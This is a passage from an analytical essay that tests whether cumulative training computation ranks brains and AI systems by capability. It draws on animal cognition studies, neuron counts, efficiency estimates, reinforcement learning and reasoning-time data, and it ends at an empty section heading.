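| System | P (operations) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 10¹¹ | Whole brain |
| Digit classifier | 10¹⁴ | Network that reads handwritten digits |
| DQN | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Network that plays Atari games |
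| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Whole brain |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Early network that labels photographs |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | Whole brain |
| Deep Speech 2 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Network that transcribes speech |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | Network that plays Go |
| CLIP | 10²¹ | Later network that labels many kinds of picture |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | Brain region |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Whole brain |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Whole brain |
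| VPT | 5 × 10²² | Network that plays Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Language model |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | Language model |
| Human language cortex | 10²⁴ | Brain region |
| Human | 10²⁵ | Whole brain |

Cannell finds a clear trend in this table for systems with a larger P to be more general and more capable. Cannell also argues that P explains the order better than any other simple measure.

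To test whether cumulative optimisation power ranks systems correctly, we need a second ranking made without counting operations. Cannell suggests imagining one by a committee of experts, but no committee produced one. The post has no intelligence scores or statistical test, so the evidence is Cannell's own judgement of where each system belongs. Cannell reports choosing the systems before calculating anything, which would reduce the risk of picking only those that fit. The exception is VPT, which Cannell added after a reader commented on the published post.

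Some of the systems have no obvious correct rank. AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any person but can do nothing else, and its cumulative optimisation power (P) places it between a lizard and a cat. Whether that is too high or too low depends on how much weight to give the range of tasks a system can do relative to their difficulty, which can't be determined from P.

### Matching networks with brains

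Cannell accepts that comparing specialists in unrelated fields is mostly meaningless, so he compares neural networks with the parts of the brain that do similar work.

Vision is the best case for the measure. P puts the three vision networks in the expected order, with the digit classifier at the bottom and CLIP at the top. Cannell judges that CLIP labels pictures about as well as people do, and places it between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. CLIP's P falls within that range, but only because the range is so wide. If human visual cortex makes up a tenth of the brain, its P is 10²⁴, a thousand times that of the owl monkey's visual cortex.

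The same numbers fit poorly with the idea that capability is proportional to P. Cannell estimates that labelling objects takes up about a tenth of the visual system, which would give the task a P of 10²³ in humans. CLIP does the same task with a hundredth of that. The gap disappears if we count the brain's operations at its average firing rate instead of its maximum, but then the whole human brain has a lower P than GPT-3.

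For language, Cannell relies on brain imaging. When people and language models process the same words, the activity inside the model can predict much of the activity in the brain's language areas. On some tests, the stronger models predict all of the variation that could be explained. This is good evidence that brains and models represent words in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how well either uses language. Cannell also estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 6 billion tokens of language by the age of 30, a fiftieth of what GPT-3 trained on.

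The language models of 2022 had poor long-term memory and reasoning. Cannell attributes this to their lack of a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex, the brain regions that people need for these things. That may be right, but it makes the comparison hard to disprove, since we could explain almost any weakness in a network by naming a brain region it lacks.

Matching networks with whole animals is even harder. VPT learned to imitate people playing Minecraft from 70,000 hours (about eight years) of video. Further training with rewards taught it to make diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. Cannell places VPT's intelligence somewhere between a cat's and a raven's. Its P is slightly above the raven's, which is close enough to fit that estimate given the uncertainty.

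VPT and cats have not been compared on a shared task, whether playing Minecraft or stalking a bird. VPT also had recordings of people doing the task it had to learn. Cannell concedes that copying people is a kind of cheating, and guesses that the same method could learn to behave like a cat in a simulated cat's life with perhaps ten times the computation. This forecast is reasonable enough, but it isn't evidence that VPT already ranks alongside a cat in capability.

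### Other measures give the same order

The order of the six whole brains is much less controversial. Hardly anyone would put a roundworm above a honey bee or a lizard above a human, so ranking these brains correctly is a very easy test.

| Animal | Synapses | Learning time (seconds) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
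| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2.2 × 10¹² | 10⁸ | 2 × 10²² |
| Human | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ | 10²⁵ |

Synapse count and learning time each put the six animals in the same order as P does. How long each animal takes to grow up is therefore enough to rank them correctly, without any knowledge of their brains. Multiplying the two measures doesn't improve the order, so these animals can't show that both matter.

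A better test would compare species that have similar brains but grow up at different speeds. Such species are hard to find. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes research by Barbara Finlay and colleagues that ties the length of development closely to final brain size in mammals from mice to humans.

The uncertainty in P matters little for the worm and the bee, which differ by a factor of a million, but it matters a lot where entries in the full table are close together. Cannell thinks the figures for brains are right to within about a factor of ten, and more than half of the neighbouring pairs differ by less than that. The choice of firing rate can also change the order. If every animal's neurons fire on average at a hundredth of the maximum rate, as Cannell estimates for people, the bee drops below the Atari program and the cat below Deep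 Speech 2.

### Do animals with bigger brains solve more problems?

Nobody has compared P with animals' scores on a set of tests, but biologists have often compared brain size with such scores. In mammals, brain size is a fair substitute for the number of synapses. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* argues that a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about the same number of synapses in every species, although the measurements come from only a few. The average synapse is also about the same size in different species, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*.

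If Cannell is right, an animal's capability should depend on the absolute size of its brain and not on the size of its body. Biologists long assumed that body size did matter, because a big animal needs a big brain just to run its body. So they used relative measures such as the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size.

In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted the cognitive performance of primates better than relative brain size did. Deaner still thought some correction for body size was probably necessary. In Grand Valley State University's account, he points out that men generally have larger brains than women but there is no consistent sex difference in IQ, and that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans.

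The largest experiment of this kind also supports absolute brain size. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swapped the tube for a transparent one, and the animal had to go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, then watched the experimenter move it to container B.

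Absolute brain volume explained 43 to 60 per cent of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on the two tasks combined, while brain volume relative to body size explained only 3 per cent of the differences in the combined score. This is the best evidence from animals that a count like Cannell's measures something real.

Brain volume was not the only thing that mattered, though. Among primates, species that ate more kinds of food also did better, and diet explained more than brain volume did when MacLean and colleagues considered the two together. The result also depended heavily on primates, which made up 23 of the 36 species. A later reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, stresses that monkeys and apes were the only animals to do better than chance on the A-not-B task. (On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues did find a link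 with brain volume in the other species.)

Crows and their relatives are a more serious problem. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 25 birds (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016).

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
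| Bonobo | 341 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |

A gorilla's brain is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's, but the jackdaws did slightly better. This doesn't show that jackdaws are as intelligent as gorillas, because the task is too easy to separate them and favours animals that have seen glass before. Kabadayi and colleagues' birds were all used to transparent surfaces, while four of the bird species in the earlier experiment improved from one trial to the next, perhaps because they were still learning what the tube was. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, also doubts that the results tell us about the evolution of self-control. Not reaching for food through a transparent tube is much simpler than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

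Another experiment used a harder problem and got a different result. Researchers gave 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species a steel-mesh box with food inside, scaled to the animal's size, and 49 opened it. Species with large brains for their bodies did better. Absolute brain size didn't reliably predict success by itself, although *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* notes that larger-brained species tended to do better. Even relative size predicted success only loosely. Bears and the dog family both have large brains for their bodies, but nine of the 13 bears opened the box, compared with six of the 25 members of the dog family.

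Both absolute and relative brain size predicted problem-solving in songbirds and their relatives, according to *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on the animals and the task. One reason may be statistical. Body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size between primates, according to *Whatever you want*, so a relative measure has very little variation left, and small errors in the data can obscure it.

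These experiments support a weak version of Cannell's claim, that an animal with a much larger brain will usually do better, at least among primates. They give no reason to trust P when two animals differ by only a factor of two or three, and they provide no evidence about learning time.

### Would counting neurons work better?

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts brain cells, has proposed the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a rival measure. Bird brains pack their neurons densely, so this could explain why ravens can be about as capable as apes. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* makes this argument by counting neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex.

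Cannell assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, which gives the raven more synapses than the cat because it has nearly twice as many neurons. If synapses were instead equally dense in both animals, the cat would have more, because its brain is about twice as big. The raven could then have a higher P only because of its longer learning time. Most measurements of synapse density come from mammals, so we don't know which method is right for a raven.

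The figure of 1,000 is also crude for mammals. It is too low for many neurons in the cortex. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives about 8,000 synapses for one common type in mice, and three to four times as many for the human equivalent. It is too high for most neurons in the cerebellum, which holds about four-fifths of a typical mammal's neurons, because most of these have only a handful of synapses each. For the cat, the two errors may roughly cancel. Counting only the neurons outside the cerebellum, at 8,000 synapses each, gives 1.9 × 10¹² synapses, not far from Cannell's 1.2 × 10¹², but the errors do not cancel for an elephant.

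### Elephants and pilot whales

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, so it ought to have a very large P. Cannell's post says that it has 2.6 × 10⁹ neurons, about three times the human number. The exponent must be a slip, since people have about 86 billion neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹, which is three times the human number.

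The slip doesn't affect Cannell's argument, which depends on where those neurons are. The cerebellum contains 97.5 per cent of them, and the elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex. Cannell concludes that elephants probably have fewer synapses than we do.

But the elephant's cortex is also more than twice as heavy as ours, and its neurons are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. A larger neuron has room for more synapses. If synapse density is about the same in all mammals, the elephant's cortex has roughly twice as many synapses as ours. Its P would then be larger than ours, unless it learns for less than half as long.

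The elephant is less of a problem for Herculano-Houzel's hypothesis, because humans have more cortical neurons than elephants. But an earlier version also counted neurons in the cerebellum, which would have ranked elephants far above humans. The hypothesis survived because it was narrowed to the cortex.

Pilot whales, a large kind of dolphin, are a problem for both measures. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, 2014) examined ten of them and estimated that each had 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice as many as a human. They concluded that the number of neurons can't explain why people are more intelligent than whales. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (*Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, 2019) report that killer whales have more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

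These figures may be much too high. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per whale in thin slices of tissue and scaled up to the whole neocortex. Another method is to grind the tissue into a uniform liquid, stain the cell nuclei and count those in a small measured amount. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, did this with half the brain of one minke whale. They estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain, where the slicing method had given 12.8 billion. They expect a pilot whale to have about 3 billion as well, but nobody has yet tested this with the newer method.

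If they are right, Herculano-Houzel's measure ranks whales alongside baboons and elephants, below the great apes. Whether this also helps Cannell depends on how we estimate synapses. If we assume a fixed number of synapses per neuron, the pilot whale has far fewer than a human, but if we assume a fixed number per cubic millimetre, the neuron count doesn't matter, and a cortex with twice the volume of ours still has twice the synapses.

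Cannell also replies that pilot whales reach sexual maturity about 50 per cent faster than people, so they have less time to learn. If this means that they take two-thirds as long, a whale with twice our synapses still has a P about a third higher than ours. The reply is also inconsistent with Cannell's human total, which assumes 32 years of learning, well past sexual maturity.

Another reply is that the open sea is a poor place to learn, with little to pick up or use as a tool. This is plausible, but P has no term for how much there is to learn from the surroundings. Cannell also argues that a big brain adds relatively little to the food a whale needs, because its body already needs so much, so evolution had less reason to make the brain efficient. This would be a fair reason to leave out very large animals if Cannell had applied it from the start, but Cannell uses it only to explain why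 two animals with huge brains haven't built a civilisation.

We also don't know how intelligent these animals are. The Asian elephants in MacLean and colleagues' experiment had the largest brains and the lowest scores on the A-not-B task, but each animal had only one test trial. Elsewhere, elephants have used tools and recognised themselves in mirrors. P may rank elephants and pilot whales correctly while people underrate them, but nobody has the evidence to show it.

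### What did evolution contribute?

Cannell's case for leaving evolution out of P rests mainly on the small size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. Cannell estimates that a honey bee's brain can store a little less than twice that much, and a human brain more than 100,000 times as much.

Most of the detail in a human brain must therefore come from learning or chance, but evolution's share may still be important. A good learning rule may take very few bits to write down but an enormous search to find. Similarly, the program that trains a neural network is tiny compared with the network's weights, but training fails if the program is bad.

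Cannell also argues that evolution is slow. By the age of 30, a person's neurons have had time for about 10¹¹ cycles of activity, which Cannell estimates is roughly the number of generations since our earliest complex-celled ancestors. But evolution tests a whole population of animals in each generation, and each animal has different genes and lives its own life, so a generation involves far more work than one cycle in one brain.

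A better defence is that P leaves out the work of developing machines, just as it leaves out the evolution that produced the cat. The figure for GPT-3 doesn't include the decades researchers spent inventing neural networks, or the training runs that failed. There's no reason to think the two contributions are equally large, but at least the table omits both.

Even so, the omission distorts comparisons between machines and small animals. A honey bee can build comb without years of practice because much of what it needs is innate. An artificial network with the same P as a bee starts with random weights and has to learn everything from its data, so we should expect it to do less than the bee.

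### Are brains efficient learners?

Natural selection need not minimise P, even if it removes brains that waste computation, as Cannell assumes. A large brain needs more food every day, and a long childhood raises the risk that an animal will die before it has any young. These are separate burdens, and the combination that reduces the animal's fitness least need not be the one with the smallest product.

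Suppose a brain could learn equally well with a thousandth of the synapses if it had ten times as long. Its P would be a hundred times smaller, but a person with that brain would need 320 years to grow up. Natural selection would favour the larger brain, and its P would overstate the difficulty of the task a hundredfold.

Cannell has since accepted that the human brain is very large for the amount of experience a person gets, judging by what works best for language models. If so, a well-designed network might match a person with a smaller P. The results for CLIP also suggest this, although they may only mean that Cannell counted too many operations for the brain. This possibility has little effect on the ranking of animals, which all face similar constraints, but it makes comparisons between animals and machines much less reliable, because an AI company can train a small network for a very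 long time without the risk of predation that animals face.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Unlike chimpanzees, humans have built cities and telescopes. Yet Cannell estimates that a human uses only about ten times as much computation for learning as a chimpanzee does, mostly because the human brain is about three times as large and learns for about twice as long. In the table, a factor of ten also separates the raven from the cat. The ratio alone therefore doesn't explain why humans and chimpanzees differ so much more in what they have achieved than ravens and cats do.

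Cannell's explanation is culture. An animal learns from its own life, which supplies at most about 10¹⁶ bits even for a human. Through language, people also learn from earlier generations. Cannell puts humanity's total experience at about 10²⁷ bits, and an educated person gets a highly compressed version of it. On this account, our ancestors' brains grew until they could invent useful things and explain them well enough to pass them on. Knowledge then began to accumulate, which made larger brains and longer childhoods more useful, and these let knowledge accumulate faster.

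The account is plausible, but it relies on something other than P. A child born 50,000 years ago had about the same number of synapses as a child born today and about as long to learn, so the two have nearly the same P, but only the child born today can learn calculus. Culture also complicates the comparison with machines, because GPT-3, CLIP and VPT all learned from things that people had written, photographed or done. GPT-3's P is about a third of a chimpanzee's, but GPT-3 learned from human writing, which no chimpanzee has had the chance to do.

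The rival view is that the human brain has some special design that other brains lack. Cannell gives three reasons to doubt this:

- **No one has found it.** Neuroscientists know of no major new structure in the human brain, and Cannell thinks they would have noticed one by 2022.
- **There was too little time.** The first humans emerged over about a million years, which is enough to adjust the size and growth of a brain but probably not to redesign it.
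- **The parts are old.** The cortex, the cerebellum and the other main structures do similar jobs in all mammals.

Cell counts support Cannell on the human brain's overall plan. A primate cortex holds more neurons than a cortex of the same mass in other mammals, as *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* explains. But the human cortex is typical for a primate. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts it at 12 to 16 billion neurons, about as many as expected in a primate with a brain of that size. Small genetic changes that prolong growth before birth may be enough to produce the human cortex, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

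The case for a special design now rests on finer details. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes features unique to humans in individual synapses, in local circuits and in the networks that link distant parts of the brain. P already includes the features that are differences in quantity, such as extra synapses on each neuron, but not those that concern how the neurons are wired together.

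Cannell's arguments are weaker against differences of this kind. Researchers could easily miss a slightly different pattern of wiring among 200 trillion synapses, even though they would notice a new organ. Such a difference would also need little time to evolve, if a few genes can triple the size of a brain. We would like to know whether a chimpanzee's brain, enlarged to human size and given a human childhood, would learn to talk, but nobody can do that experiment.

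Cannell's other evidence comes from AI. People once thought that chess, vision, Go and language each needed something unique to the human mind, but machines have learned to do each using fairly general methods and a great deal of computation. This is good evidence that a machine can learn language without a special organ for it. It is weaker evidence about how people learn language, because GPT-3 needed about fifty times as many words as a person hears or reads by the age of 30. Children could need fewer words because of scale, because of everything else they see and touch, or because of the wiring that P leaves out.

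## Does more training computation make a system more general?

In the 2022 post, Cannell hypothesises that more training computation allows a system to be both more general and more capable. Under this hypothesis, each requires extra computation because an efficient general system often needs many specialised parts. Training one network to play Go and label photographs requires computation for both skills, except where one skill helps with the other.

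The total amount of training computation doesn't determine how developers divide it among tasks. AlphaGo used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations and the image model CLIP about 10²¹, so they are close in P. But AlphaGo can only play Go, while CLIP can label many kinds of picture, including kinds its developers never trained it to name. Doubling AlphaGo's training would have produced a stronger Go player that still couldn't label pictures. CLIP is broader because it learned from a huge variety of captioned pictures, while AlphaGo learned from Go games.

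### What a blind search can buy

For Levin search, a very simple learning method, we can calculate how broad a range of tasks a given P can cover and how difficult those tasks can be. Levin search runs every possible program until one solves the task, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It works on any task where a computer can check the answer. It takes about 2^Kt steps, where Kt is Levin's measure of difficulty, so if one step counts as one operation, a search with P operations can solve tasks up to a difficulty of log₂ P. That is about 76 bits for 10²³ operations and 83 bits for 10²⁵, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 3.3 bits.

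If the operations have to cover N unrelated tasks, each task gets P ÷ N of them, and the limit falls to log₂(P ÷ N).

| Operations | One task | 1,000 tasks | 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ (honey bee) | 56 bits | 47 bits | 37 bits |
| 10²¹ (CLIP) | 70 bits | 60 bits | 50 bits |
| 10²³ | 76 bits | 66 bits | 56 bits |
| 10²⁵ (human) | 83 bits | 73 bits | 63 bits |

With a thousand times more computation, a developer can either add ten bits of difficulty on the same tasks or cover a thousand times as many tasks at the same difficulty. Both require extra computation, as Cannell holds, and P alone can't show which one the developer chose.

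The table also gives reason to doubt that performance is proportional to P. A Levin search with a fixed budget for each task solves every task up to its limit and none beyond it. By the measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, it is fully general and its capability equals the limit. With a human's P its capability is 83, and with a honey bee's it is 56. The human's P is a hundred million times larger, but the resulting capability is only about one and a half times as high.

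Capability would be proportional to computation if we measured it as 2^Kt instead of Kt. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), we can't determine from the results which scale is right. But on either scale, a search needs ten times the computation for every 3.3 bits of extra difficulty.

Trained networks do far better than brute-force search because each training example shows which way to adjust every weight at once. The examples also supply most of the information, so the network doesn't have to find it by chance. A 76-bit program is about as long as a ten-letter word, while GPT-3's weights take up nearly 3 trillion bits. Brute-force search could not find a particular setting of those weights in 3 × 10²³ operations, but training can find a useful one.

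This works only when a slightly better network makes slightly smaller errors. Guessing a password gives no such guidance, because a guess with one wrong letter fails as completely as a random one. On tasks like that, a network has little advantage over a search.

Networks can also reuse what they learn, whereas a Levin search starts from nothing on every task. A model that has learned to read English needs much less extra training for law and medicine than it would if the two subjects had nothing in common. A network may therefore need much less computation to cover many tasks than the table implies. How much less depends on how far the tasks overlap, which P also leaves out.

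### Better algorithms

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there replies that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations the year before. P therefore ranks Grok 4 above most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier after it.

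Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that computation tracks frontier capability less closely than people expected, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals. If so, P is a poor way to compare the capability of models from different companies, even those released in the same month.

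Cannell could reply that the hypothesis covers only efficient learners, so Grok 4 doesn't count. But Grok 4 was among the best models when it came out, so it would have to count as an efficient learner in 2025 and an inefficient one in 2026, even though the model hadn't changed.

Another reply is that researchers need computation to find the algorithms. Cannell argued in 2022 that ideas are easy to come up with but testing them in large training runs takes a lot of computation. McCandlish likewise says that computation remains an important foundation for AI research. This may well explain why algorithms improve so fast, but the operations researchers use for experiments aren't part of any one model's P.

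Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² operations in 2026, which is the P of VPT, the Minecraft program that Cannell placed between a cat and a raven.

### Effective compute

The usual solution is to measure effective compute instead of training compute, counting a more efficient method as if it were more computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate it. Suppose the company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates from its records of how the 2025 methods improve with scale that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model.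 The new methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient, and the new model's effective compute is 10²⁶ operations in 2025 terms.

Effective compute fits the history of AI much better than Cannell's P does, but only because it is calculated from how well the model performed. If the 2026 model had turned out worse, and the old methods could have matched it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute would have been 5 × 10²⁵. No possible result could therefore contradict the claim that effective compute determines capability. P measures effort rather than results, so it might fail to predict how well a model performs.

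Epoch AI's estimate has the same limitation. It compares models' scores with their training compute and attributes any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain to better software. Because each model has only one score, the estimate can't show whether better software made models broader or only better at the kinds of task in the benchmarks. If newer models score higher because they reason for longer before answering, the method also attributes that gain to more efficient training.

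Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency also undermines the comparison with brains. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year since 2022, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations using 2022 algorithms. To compare this with a human's 10²⁵, we would need to know which year's algorithms the brain's learning resembles. The only obvious way to find out is to look at how capable people are, which is what the comparison was supposed to predict.

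Researchers can still use effective compute to make a real prediction if they fix the efficiency figure in advance. They could measure it in small training runs and use it to predict the results of a large one, or measure it on mathematics and use it to predict results in law. But predictions from small runs will be wrong if a method's advantage changes with scale.

### Gains that depend on scale

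Davidson says that many methods help more in larger training runs. His example is the mixture of experts, a network of many parts, only a few of which process any one token. In his invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. So no single multiplier describes the method, and two researchers who measured it at different scales would disagree about every model's effective compute.

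Davidson suggests that a company should also test its new methods at last year's scale. In his example, 10²⁵ operations with the 2026 methods match 2.5 × 10²⁵ with the old ones, so the gain is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. He thinks the distortion is probably small in practice, because companies seem to repeat these measurements every few months, before their training runs have grown much. That may be right for successive models from one company, but the distortion may not be small in comparisons of systems across the fourteen powers of ten in Cannell's table.

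Mixtures of experts cause another problem for that table. Cannell counts every synapse at the maximum firing rate because artificial networks do the arithmetic even for idle connections. But a mixture of experts skips most of its connections. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, uses only about a thirtieth of its weights for each token. If we count only the active connections in these models, we should do the same for brains, and that lowers the human total towards 10²³.

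*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the best public experiment on where efficiency gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

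If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than doubling every year. This is far below Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year. Part of the gap may come from methods that help only at larger scales, since companies' training runs are millions of times bigger. But Patel and Han also left out everything companies keep secret and everything done after the model has learned to predict text, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gap is due to scale.

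P does not account for the quality of training data, which matters for generality. A step spent on a badly scraped advertisement counts the same as one spent on a clear explanation of photosynthesis. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies how AI improves with scale, gives the example of a model that learns from Wikipedia and then from an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions of nursery rhymes would keep improving and its P would keep growing, but the model would hardly become more useful or more general.

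### Learning from rewards

Developers now train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

P counts operations in pretraining and reinforcement learning equally, but a model learns very different amounts from them. In pretraining, every token in the text is used to correct the model's prediction. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

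The operations nevertheless seem to be used very effectively. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which is roughly how poorly the model predicts, on average, the next token in text it hasn't seen before. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Comparing models with nearly the same loss can therefore show what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

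| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 score far above GPT-4o, although their pretraining was no better. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models and perhaps 10 per cent for o3. If so, P is almost the same for the first three models in the table. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run, so its P is almost certainly higher than o3's, but it scores 12 points lower.

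Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only because it started from almost nothing. Ord calculates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. When reinforcement learning is 1 per cent of the total, a tenfold increase adds very little. Once it equals pretraining, as xAI's chart suggests it did for Grok 4, a tenfold increase makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much compute. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

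These ratios are rough. Ord read them from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and nearly all of them concern one company's models on a few tests. Some readers replied that newer training recipes might scale much better than those behind the charts. Still, how much an operation improves a model clearly depends on the training stage it belongs to and on how much training the model has already had in that stage, and P accounts for neither.

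### Thinking for longer

According to Ord, most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought. In one comparison, reinforcement learning gave a modest gain when answer length stayed the same and a much bigger one when the model could write about 30 times as much before answering. Letting a model think 100 times longer typically raises its score on a reasoning test from about 20 to 80 per cent.

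P leaves out the computation a model does while answering, and adding it to the total wouldn't help. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁶. If training took 10²⁶, even the longer chain increases the total by only one part in 5 billion. The same model could score 20 per cent on a test with short chains and 80 per cent with long ones, and its P would be the same to nine digits even if the chains were counted.

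A model's weights don't change when people use it, so answering a million other people's questions doesn't make it any better at answering yours. The total computation across all users is therefore a poor measure of the model's capability, even though it would be enormous, since companies already spend more on running models than on training them.

A third possibility is an exchange rate between training and reasoning time. Ord draws on two estimates that a model gains about as much from thinking 1,000 times longer as from 100 times more training. This is effective compute again, with the rate inferred from performance, and there is no reason for it to be the same for every kind of task. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that misreads a picture can still give a wrong answer after reasoning for a long time.

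A sensible description of a current system therefore includes at least two figures: the computation used to train it and the computation it may use on each task.

### Did pretraining stall?

Ord concluded in October 2025 that AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. In his view, pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning was about to become too expensive, so the only remaining option was to let models think for longer. If he was right, Cannell's hypothesis would have stopped holding once training computation reached about the human total.

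GPT-4.5 disappointed people at OpenAI, which was one reason to think that pretraining had stalled. Readers objected that it had used only 10 to 15 times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. One reader added that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

OpenAI has since published better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that earlier models couldn't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and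 by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, rightly takes this as confirmation that pretraining still works. The same figures largely support Ord on the years before he wrote, though he was wrong to expect pretraining progress to stay slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

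Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI's older models divided text into different tokens, which changes the average surprise per token. But OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, so that can't explain a break in 2026.

None of this shows that P is a good measure of capability. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, but does not say how much each contributed. The loss may be a better guide than P to what pretraining achieved, because it measures how much the model learned rather than how many operations the training used.

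### Broader, or better at tasks with clear answers?

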